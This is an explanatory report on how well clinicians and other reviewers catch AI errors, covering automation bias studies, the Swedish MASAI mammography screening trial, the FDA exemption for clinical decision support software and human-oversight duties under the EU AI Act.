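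Careful checking also takes time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers built a tool to compare AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing a draft than writing the message themselves. A doctor with a full inbox must then either lose time or check less.

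### Two measured rates in the residual-error formula

The earlier example used 10,000 cases and a system with a 2% error rate, which gives 200 errors. The table applies the same formula to two measured detection rates and to the 90% rate that process engineers assume for an operator responding to a clear alarm.

| Detection rate | Where it comes from | Errors caught | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
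| 45.5% | Very experienced radiologists, wrong mammogram ratings | 91 | 109 |
| 33.4% | Primary care doctors, faulty message drafts | 67 | 133 |
| 90% | Process engineers' working assumption | 180 | 20 |

If a developer assumed that reviewers would catch 90% of errors, but they performed like the doctors in the message experiment, more than six times as many errors would remain as planned. To get back to 20 remaining errors without better reviewers, the developer would have to cut the system's error rate from 2% to 0.3%.

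Neither rate applies directly to a system that is wrong in 2% of cases. The AI output was wrong for 30% of the 40 test mammograms and in 22% of the message drafts, and the researchers chose which errors to include.

The formula also leaves out correct outputs that reviewers overrule. In the mammography experiment, the very experienced readers gave a wrong rating 17.7% of the time even when the suggestion was right. At that rate, they would add more than 1,700 errors to 9,800 correct outputs, many times the 91 they would remove. The actual harm would be much smaller, because many disagreements on the BI-RADS scale don't affect treatment, and the experiment's mammograms may not resemble those in a normal day's work.

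### What happened in the MASAI trial

The strongest evidence for combining doctors and AI comes from breast screening in southwest Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or to reading with AI support. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure and its early results.

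In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or lower, and two read each of the 7.2% that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or higher. A radiologist made every decision to call a woman back for further tests, and could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

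The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final analysis in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The table combines data from both papers with the counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

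| Outcome | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women called back who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more. The result met that standard but does not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers.

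Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without. Most of the gain comes from the 76 additional cancers found at screening, and much less from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by much more than 11. Some of the 76 would presumably have been found at the next screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless, and most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, so earlier detection is the more plausible explanation for many of them.

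### How the Swedish design guided the readers

The MASAI researchers changed the radiologists' routine in several ways. A hospital could instead introduce the same software, keep its existing routine and tell radiologists to be careful.

The software, not a radiologist, determined which examinations got a second reader. This shifted radiologists' attention from examinations where cancer was rare to those where it was most likely. The danger was that radiologists would miss cancers with low scores, because those examinations had only one reader, who could see the score. If they had missed many, a good number should have appeared as interval cancers, but the final results show no increase in interval cancers.

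Radiologists were to read the examination with the software's marks hidden and turn them on at the end, so that they searched the image before the marks could draw their eyes. But they saw the overall risk score from the beginning. The researchers intended this as a "beneficial bias" that would make readers more suspicious of high-risk examinations and less inclined to raise false alarms on low-risk ones.

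The procedure also sent examinations to standard double reading when the software could not analyze them, as happened with 342 women because of software failure. No radiologist had to notice a missing score and decide what to do, so the procedure avoided the sort of gap that left heart recordings unread in the Braemar recall.

None of these measures is strictly a design-level control, because a radiologist still has to recognize the tumor, but they leave fewer things dependent on memory and good intentions.

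The radiologists remained willing to disagree with the software. It labeled 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and the researchers told the radiologists to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They called back only 38.9%, about 255 women. If they had followed the software every time, roughly 400 more women would have had further tests. The inexperienced readers in the aneurysm experiment, by contrast, often accepted false alarms. Fourteen of the 16 MASAI radiologists had more than five years' experience of reading screening mammograms, and 11 read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

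Rejecting a flag is easier than noticing that one is missing, and MASAI did not measure how often radiologists found cancers that the software had scored low or left unmarked. The 80.5% sensitivity describes the whole procedure, including the software, the readers and the meetings. A manufacturer could cite it as evidence that a screening program can use AI in this way, but not that radiologists catch 80% of the software's misses.

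Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the trial took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and moderately to highly experienced radiologists. A clinic with less experienced radiologists could get different results from the same software. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening, so data from a wider range of radiologists should become available.

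### What helps people catch errors

MASAI changed several things at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered. Other studies have tested single changes, with mostly modest results.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Such a warning is a form of information for safety, the control that device rules rank lowest. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, but the faulty recommendations still lowered their scores. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course helped, only that such a course isn't enough to make doctors reliable checkers.

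Whether people think the advice comes from a machine also seems to make little difference. Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians advice written by humans and labeled some of it as coming from AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label. This may have less to do with deference to computers than with how hard it is to ignore a plausible answer after reading it.

The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining a system's conclusions does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations. In the study of rare blood diseases, additional step-by-step reasoning from the models did not make up for the harm from biased output. A fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis may be more persuasive than a bare answer. The same review notes that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. This suggests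 that an explanation would help most when it makes checking quicker, such as by linking a statement in a draft message to the line in the record that supports it.

**Confidence displays.** Some developers show users how certain the system is. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on a framework that tells radiologists how reliable the AI's reading of a mammogram is. Its use was associated with a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of negative results were correct. These figures measure diagnostic accuracy and do not show whether radiologists caught more of the AI's errors. The test cases must also have included far more cancers than ordinary screening does. In MASAI, fewer than 1% of women had cancer, so if a program had called every mammogram normal, more than 99% of its negative results would have been correct.

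**Withholding doubtful answers.** Jabbour and colleagues tested a stronger measure, in which the software hides predictions that are likely to be wrong. Clinicians instead saw a message saying that the model deferred to them. Before starting, they had to confirm they understood that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

Hiding the predictions recovered part of the accuracy that clinicians lost when they saw wrong ones. But it also changed the kind of mistake they made, as they left a condition untreated more often than clinicians working without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. Perhaps they took a hidden prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had confirmed that it wasn't one. The researchers note that undertreatment may do more harm than overtreatment in this condition.

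The filter in this experiment was also better than any that a hospital could buy. The researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, and also hid a few correct ones to make the filter less perfect. A real filter would have to work without the diagnoses, so it would let some wrong predictions through.

A doctor who records an opinion before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then reassessed them with AI output. When they changed a rating, their reasons were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted and trusting the AI more than their own judgment. When they changed only their level of confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. Reading first therefore does not stop doctors from deferring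 to the AI later, but it leaves a record of their first opinion that a hospital can use to check whether the AI's influence was good or bad.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a more thorough version, tested in a study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score passed a set threshold, the case went to a consensus conference even when neither radiologist had found anything. This arrangement performed better than conventional double reading. The AI cannot bias the first two opinions, and if it misses a cancer, either radiologist can still catch it. However, the arrangement saves none of the initial readings, whereas MASAI cut the number of readings by almost half.

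Aubreville had the pathology experts make some of their estimates under time pressure. Wrong advice did not overturn right judgments more often in those cases, but the errors appeared to be worse. Performance fell more sharply among experts who relied more on the AI, and the experts' estimates moved closer to the AI's. Giving hospital staff more time might therefore make these errors smaller but not less frequent. With only 28 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on frequency.

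More experienced clinicians were better at resisting wrong advice in the mammography and aneurysm experiments, and relied less on AI in Aubreville's. Experience is the only advantage on this list that a hospital cannot add by changing the software.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill they need

If experienced readers are the best checkers, AI could weaken this safeguard by giving them less practice. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to highlight possible polyps on the video during colonoscopy. They compared only colonoscopies done without AI, before and after the centers began using it.

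Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of these unassisted examinations before their centers adopted AI and in 22.4% afterward. A fall of six percentage points within months is large for doctors who already had considerable experience. But the study didn't randomly assign centers to adopt AI, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients. The study justifies concern and further measurement, but it is weak evidence for a general claim that AI makes doctors worse.

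The effect on doctors in training could be larger, because they have less skill to fall back on. The inexperienced mammography readers performed as well as their seniors whenever the AI's suggestion was right. Residents who always see the AI's suggestion might do the same for years, and the gap in skill would show only when the system failed.

Screening programs that adopt the MASAI procedure will face this problem. Radiologists did about 48,000 fewer readings in the AI group than in the control group, so a program must either employ fewer radiologists or give each of them fewer mammograms to read. It could check whether radiologists' skills are declining by keeping some reading sessions free of AI and comparing their results from year to year.

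## The US exemption for software whose advice a clinician can check

Whether FDA regulates software in the United States can depend partly on whether a clinician can check its advice. Clinical decision support software helps health care professionals choose tests, diagnoses and treatments. The 21st Century Cures Act, which became law on December 13, 2016, removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device. The exemption is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

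Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that developers of exempt software don't have to meet FDA's device requirements before or after sale. So they don't need to follow the rules on design controls, the documented process for developing and checking a device's design. FDA's recommendations on human factors validation don't apply to them either.

### The four conditions

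Software must meet all four conditions to qualify. The examples come from FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not binding.

| Condition | What the software must be intended to do | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Work without analyzing medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Uses a radiologist's written report | Reads the scan itself |
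| Medical information | Display, analyze or print information about a patient, or other medical information such as guidelines | Uses a single blood glucose result | Uses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| Support for a professional | Give a health care professional recommendations on prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Lists asthma treatments for a doctor | Calculates insulin doses for a patient |
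| Independent review | Let the professional review the basis of each recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it | Shows how a patient's data match a kidney disease guideline | Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without showing which variables mattered |

The data source condition excludes programs that analyze mammograms, brain scans or heart recordings. The exemption therefore mainly concerns software that works with text and individual test results.

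As worded, the independent review condition depends on what the developer intends, so a product could qualify even if many doctors accept its recommendations without checking them, as long as the developer designed and marketed it for doctors who do check. An early commentary, FDLI's *21st Century Cures Act Provides (Some) Clarity on FDA's Regulation of Software*, noted that it was unclear what standard would apply in deciding whether a professional could "independently review" a recommendation or would "rely primarily" on it.

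FDA mostly asks developers to disclose information so that clinicians can check the software's advice. Developers should identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show relevant facts about the patient and note any missing data. In one of FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments fails because the doctor can't get the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or see which studies best match the patient. Software that ranks chemotherapy drugs passes because it provides both.

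In both examples, FDA writes that the professional "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to assess the studies. It doesn't ask the developer to show that professionals read them. FDA adds that developers may need usability testing "in some cases", but it doesn't identify those cases or set a minimum share of wrong recommendations that users must catch.

Congress limited the exemption. It doesn't cover software that meets the legal criteria for Class III, the highest-risk class of device. The Secretary of Health and Human Services can also bring a type of software back under regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

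### The conflict with the ranking of controls

Device rules rank information for users last among risk controls, and a manufacturer that relies on users to prevent serious harm should test whether they actually prevent it. The Cures Act exempts some software from those rules partly because clinicians can check its advice. A developer whose software fails only the exemption's independent review condition can add the missing disclosures and may then never have to test whether doctors use them.

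The two approaches don't strictly contradict each other. Manufacturers use the ranking to make a device safer, while the exemption determines which products FDA oversees. Congress could reasonably leave some risks to professional licensing and malpractice law, but an exemption designed that way would presumably depend on how serious the harm could be, as FDA's definition of a critical task does. None of the four conditions refers to severity, so software that ranks chemotherapy drugs can qualify even though a wrong choice could kill the patient.

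Design-level controls also do not help software meet the conditions, but a clear explanation of each recommendation does. For example, a built-in limit that blocks tenfold overdoses makes a product safer without bringing it any closer to qualifying.

### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA issued its first final guidance on the exemption in September 2022. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022) is a transcript of it, despite the date in the title. According to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, the guidance significantly narrowed the exemption compared with FDA's 2019 draft.

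Much of FDA's reasoning in 2022 concerned automation bias. FDA argued that people are more likely to accept software's advice without considering other information when it gives a single answer than when it gives a list of options. It added that urgency increases the bias because users have no time to look further. FDA therefore treated single recommendations and time-critical advice as directing a professional's judgment rather than supporting it.

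FDA replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on January 29.

| Subject | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single recommendation | Fails the support condition, so the software is a device | Still fails, but FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions |
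| A risk score for a specific disease | Fails the support condition | FDA removed this general rule and won't enforce the requirements for some longer-term scores, but still regulates a score for cardiovascular events in the next 24 hours |
| Time-critical advice | Fails the support and review conditions | Fails the review condition, and some examples still cite both |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single answer or under time pressure | FDA kept the point about time pressure and removed the one about single answers |
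| Description of the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as the user needs |

FDA calls its policy on single recommendations "enforcement discretion", meaning that the software is still legally a device but FDA chooses not to apply the requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA can withdraw this discretion later, more easily than it could reverse a statement that such software met the condition.

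In 2022, FDA supported its statement about single answers with a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference, which was weak evidence for a rule about doctors. FDA dropped the rule in its 2026 guidance without offering evidence that doctors review single answers better than it had assumed. It now cites the same paper for the effect of time pressure.

Lawyers differ on how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor and find it unusual that FDA made them without public comment. A developer whose software gives one recommendation may no longer need FDA clearance before selling it, which can be a large change in practice.

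### A sepsis alarm and an antibiotic recommendation

Suppose a hospital program analyzes test results and notes in patients' records and sounds an alarm when someone may have sepsis. FDA lists such software as a device in both versions of the guidance. A second program recommends one antibiotic for a patient with a less urgent infection, based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. FDA gives this as an example of enforcement discretion in the 2026 version. The table assumes that both programs make the recommended disclosures.

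| Condition | Sepsis alarm, 2022 | Sepsis alarm, 2026 | Antibiotic, 2022 | Antibiotic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Medical information | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Support for a professional | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met, but not enforced if only one option is appropriate |
| Independent review | Not met, too little time | Not met, too little time | Met | Met |
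| Result | Regulated device | Regulated device | Regulated device | Device in law, requirements not enforced |

The alarm meets the data source condition only if it uses occasional measurements. FDA counts hourly heart rate and oxygen readings as a pattern, so an alarm that analyzed those would fail this condition too.

Under the 2022 guidance, FDA could ask the antibiotic program's developer before sale how it knew that doctors would catch wrong recommendations. The 2026 guidance lets the developer sell the program without answering that question, but it doesn't change how many errors doctors catch.

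The new policy is also partly circular, because FDA's leniency depends on there being only one appropriate option, but the software determines how many options the doctor sees. Suppose it recommends a penicillin because it missed an allergy mentioned in an old letter. Penicillin is then inappropriate, but the doctor sees no alternative that might raise a doubt. A doctor who checks only whether penicillin suits the infection will find nothing wrong, though one who checks the list of inputs may notice that the letter is missing.

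### What this means for language models

FDA's 2026 guidance lists AI among the methods a developer might use but doesn't mention language models. Several of the new examples still describe work that language models can do. One program summarizes a radiologist's findings and adds a diagnostic recommendation. Another proposes a diagnosis from symptoms and laboratory values, and a third writes a treatment plan for a patient with cognitive impairment. In each case, FDA expects a professional to review, revise and finalize the output. Doctors did the same in the experiment with AI-drafted patient messages and missed about two-thirds of the errors.

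A language model may have trouble meeting FDA's expectations about sources. FDA would still regulate the radiology program if its recommendation used information that nobody could trace to well-understood and accepted sources. A developer whose model draws on text from across the internet could find it hard to show that the model's recommendations don't use such information. The developer would have a better case if the model retrieved named clinical guidelines and linked each recommendation to the relevant passage.

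FDA also wants doctors to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A language model can write a convincing rationale for a recommendation, but the rationale may not reflect how the model arrived at it. Doctors can still judge whether the recommendation is defensible by comparing the rationale with a guideline, though they may not be able to tell whether the model would give the same advice for a similar patient.

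Doctors can ask a general-purpose chatbot about routine matters, such as cholesterol, and about emergencies, such as a stroke in progress. A developer seeking the exemption would have to exclude time-critical questions from the product's intended use. Blocking those questions would be more reliable than telling doctors not to ask them.

In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on generative AI, which includes language models. On the paper's web page, FDA states that it is not guidance and does not propose policy changes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a framework that rates software on how independently it acts and how harmful a wrong output would be. FDA would use the substance of an output to judge how strongly it directs the user, so adding "talk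 to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Software for patients might be rated riskier because patients can't check the output.

This framework accounts for severity, which the exemption's four conditions leave out, and the proposed tests cover automation bias. But Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA doesn't explain which generative AI functions count as devices, and that formal policy could be months or years away. If FDA adopts the framework, two products built on the same language model could face very different scrutiny if only one qualifies for the exemption. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asks FDA not to apply the framework to software that falls outside the device definition. It also warns that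 poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools.

### Whether the exemption is justified

Doctors have long consulted textbooks, guidelines and colleagues without FDA's involvement. Software that finds the right guideline for a patient does much the same thing faster. Many of the exempt functions, such as warnings about drug interactions, allergies and duplicate tests, carry little risk and prevent human errors. If each needed FDA review, hospitals would get them later and some developers might not build them. Doctors may also know things about the patient that are not in the record, which is a good reason to leave the decision to them.

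Critics of the 2022 guidance also argued that FDA had added conditions Congress never wrote. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports attorney Brad Thompson's view that the test for time-critical decisions went beyond the statute and hampered both developers and physicians. The chairman of the Senate health committee and others made similar criticisms, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). They have a point, since the statute's four conditions don't mention urgency or automation bias. But a doctor with no time to review a recommendation cannot review it independently, so FDA's exclusion of urgent decisions fits the law's purpose.

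The comparison with textbooks is weaker for software that recommends a treatment for a particular patient. A doctor has to work out how a textbook applies to the patient, but may do no more than check the software's answer. Gonzalez and Newberger think FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but question whether it has now put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if developers haven't properly validated them.

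The exemption also makes problems with exempt software harder to detect, because developers don't have to report recalls of it to FDA. The Cures Act requires a public report every two years on the risks and benefits of exempt software, most recently FDA's *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions* (2024). But the report relies on information the government already has, so it would miss harm that nobody had connected with the software.

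Some health care providers don't want the responsibility for checking AI. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups are lobbying FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups are campaigning about regulated devices, but their argument applies at least as strongly to exempt software, which may reach doctors without any FDA review.

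FDA could keep the exemption and still ask for evidence where a wrong recommendation could cause serious harm. A developer could run a test with seeded errors, like the one outlined for chest scans, and show the software's explanations and source links to only half of the doctors. If both groups caught the same share of errors, the explanations and links would not be helping doctors find them, and the developer would have little basis for claiming that its software enables independent review. FDA already tells developers that they may need usability testing to show that they meet this condition, so it could recommend such a test for high-risk recommendations but not for allergy warnings or guideline searches.

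## The EU AI Act, which ranks controls and also requires human oversight

In the United States, software can escape device regulation partly because a clinician can check its advice. Under the EU AI Act, having a person involved does not stop an AI system from counting as high-risk, according to *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm Arthur Cox. Human oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems.

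The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on August 1, 2024. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. The Act divides the duties for these systems between the provider, which puts a system on the market, and the deployer, the organization that uses it. Article 9 requires providers to manage risk, Article 14 requires them to make oversight possible, and Article 26 requires deployers to carry it out. None of the three articles applies yet, because EU legislators postponed them in July 2026.

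### Article 9 beside the device ranking

The European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces the text as it stood on July 27, 2026. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then adopt measures that make the residual risk acceptable. Article 9(5) lists three kinds of measures, which closely match those in the Medical Device Regulation (MDR):

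| | MDR, Annex I | AI Act, Article 9(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through safe design and manufacture | Eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through design and development |
| Protection | Where appropriate, protection measures, including alarms if necessary, for risks that remain | Where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that remain |
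| Information | Information for safety and, where appropriate, training for users | Information for deployers and, where appropriate, training |

The MDR requires manufacturers to follow its list in order of priority. Article 9(5) of the AI Act has no such wording, but design still comes first, because mitigation and control measures are for risks that the provider cannot eliminate. The text is less clear about whether control measures take priority over information.

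The AI Act also refers to training for deployers, while the MDR refers to training for users. In a hospital, the deployer is usually the hospital and the user is the doctor, so a provider could train the hospital's managers but not the doctors who check the output. Article 9(5) does require providers to consider the knowledge, experience and training they can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which people will use the system, so a provider that sells to small clinics shouldn't assume that a specialist will review every result.

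### What Article 14 asks of the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, the provider of a hiring tool could program it to hold every rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. It could also leave the software unchanged and tell employers to have a recruiter look at the rejections. The hold is an approval gate, while the advice to employers is much closer to information for safety.

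Whichever measures the provider chooses, the system must enable its overseers to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or a similar procedure

The provision on automation bias names a psychological tendency, which few laws do, but it requires only that overseers be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. People who know about a bias can still have it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The paper treats such errors as a failure that the provision anticipates but cannot prevent.

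The powers to override and stop a system are easier for a provider to supply and for an inspector to verify. They help only if the overseer knows when to use them, and stopping the system can't undo a rejection letter that has already gone out.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Working separately prevents one person from copying the other, but both still look at the same pair of faces. If a close resemblance fools them both, the second check adds little, as with the nurses' overlapping checks on the Alaris SE pump.

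The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

### What the deployer has to do

Article 26, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

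These duties cover conditions that the provider can't control. A recruiter with 15 minutes for each application will probably catch more errors than one with 15 seconds. The provider could test its tool at a realistic pace and state a maximum workload in the instructions, which the deployer would then be required to follow. However, Article 26 also leaves the deployer free to organize its own resources when it implements oversight, so an employer might dispute how far such a limit binds it.

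*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reports that companies that deploy AI tend to point to an organizational chart as proof that they have met these duties and assume that is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for oversight and perhaps who has authority, but not whether that person has time to read the outputs.

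Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That may be too short for a hospital that wants to estimate its doctors' detection rate, because some missed errors are discovered only a year or two later.

Article 26 places its duties on the organization, not on the individual overseer. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022), a study of public services, criticized the draft law for putting little emphasis on overseers' own responsibilities. However, a duty on individuals could make a clerk legally liable for errors that the workload made almost impossible to catch.

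### Whether oversight counts toward acceptable risk

The Act does not specify how Articles 9 and 14 fit together. Human oversight could be a layer that the provider adds after reducing the risk to an acceptable level by other means, or it could be one of the control measures used to reach that level.

Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 200 of every 10,000 applicants, and making every technically feasible design improvement would cut that to 120. The provider has set 100 as the most it can accept. If oversight is a further layer, the tool fails because the recruiters' corrections don't count towards that limit. If oversight is a control measure, recruiters who catch half of the errors reduce the total to 60, and the tool passes. But if they catch only 10%, 108 wrongful rejections remain and the tool fails.

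Articles 14(2) and 9(3) give some support to the further-layer reading. Under Article 14(2), oversight aims to prevent or minimize risks "in particular where such risks persist despite the application of other requirements", and those requirements include Article 9. Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information, and does not mention a reviewer.

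Reading oversight as a control measure fits the rest of the text better. "In particular" means that oversight can also address other risks. Oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risk, as control measures do, and providers can build oversight measures into a system's design. Article 9(4) also requires providers to consider how the Act's requirements work in combination, which would be hard to do if they had to leave out oversight.

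Even on the control-measure reading, a provider can't use a reviewer as a substitute for better design. Article 9(5) requires it to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, regardless of who checks the output afterward. If the hiring tool's provider could feasibly cut errors from 200 to 120, it would have to, even if recruiters could catch enough of the 200 to make the result acceptable.

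The guidance on medical AI also supports treating oversight as a control measure. MDCG 2025-6 is a set of questions and answers for manufacturers who must comply with both the MDR and the AI Act. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025), which consists of representatives of all EU member states, endorsed it jointly with the EU's AI Board. The document is neither legally binding nor an official position of the Commission.

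MDCG addresses whether human oversight, such as a stop button, can be part of existing risk management. It says oversight could be understood as a risk management measure, then lists the MDR's three ranks. It does not assign oversight to any one rank, so the sensible interpretation is that each oversight measure should be ranked by its own features.

Under MDCG guidance, human oversight also includes built-in operational constraints that the system cannot override. A dose limit of this kind is a design-level control. The term "human oversight" is therefore broader in European guidance than in ordinary use, and a manufacturer that claims to have it may be describing a strong safeguard or a weak one.

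Human intervention can itself be a hazard. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical device, whose software should not allow a person to intervene during critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. The manufacturer has to decide in its risk assessment when the surgeon can take over.

### Whether anyone must show that overseers catch errors

Article 9 provides the strongest basis for demanding such evidence. Providers must test high-risk systems before sale to ensure that the systems comply with all the requirements in the same section of the Act, which includes Article 14. They must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance. Read literally, these rules require a provider to set both a measure of whether people can oversee its system effectively and a passing score for that measure.

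The detection rate is an obvious metric. A provider could require, for example, that reviewers catch at least 80% of seeded errors, with 95% confidence. But the Act doesn't name a metric, so another provider could choose how quickly people find the stop button, or their scores on a quiz about the system's limits. Both tests would be easier to pass and would provide little evidence of whether reviewers notice wrong answers.

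MDCG leaves this choice open too. It notes that the AI Act adds a requirement to validate medical AI for human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and that device manufacturers must apply usability engineering and reduce the risk of use errors. Those errors could include a doctor's failure to catch a wrong output. But in its answers on usability, oversight and validation, MDCG doesn't set a detection rate or describe a test with wrong outputs.

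Technical standards will probably matter more in practice than the wording of the Act, because a provider that follows a harmonized European standard can presume it meets the matching legal requirement. The Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on both risk management and human oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two relevant projects that were still in development, a trustworthiness framework from CEN and CENELEC and the international standard ISO/IEC 42105. In July 2026, EU legislators cited the delay in standards as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

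Official guidance is also incomplete. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines* (2026), published in May, cover only which systems count as high-risk. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements.

Langer and colleagues expect compliance checks to fall somewhere between checklists and experiments. The checklist items below on training, automation bias and the stop button are based on their examples, and each is paired with a test of the same ability.

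| What the overseer must be able to do | Checklist item | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | The overseer has had adequate training | Ask the overseer to pick out the cases that the system is likely to get wrong |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Someone has told the overseer about it | Compare the overseer's decisions with and without wrong advice |
| Override the output | The interface has an override function | Count the wrong outputs that the overseer corrects and the right ones that the overseer spoils |
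| Stop the system | There is a stop button | Simulate a malfunction and record whether the overseer stops it in time |

The doctors in the Pakistani trial of ChatGPT advice would probably have met the checklist items on training and automation bias, but faulty advice still lowered their scores.

A more detailed checklist may not solve the problem. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) gives employers and developers guiding questions on each part of Article 14. Some are useful for design, such as whether more than one person oversees each case, whether overseers can correct rankings, and which design choices reduce automation bias. But a company could answer them all in detail without knowing how many of the system's errors its recruiters catch.

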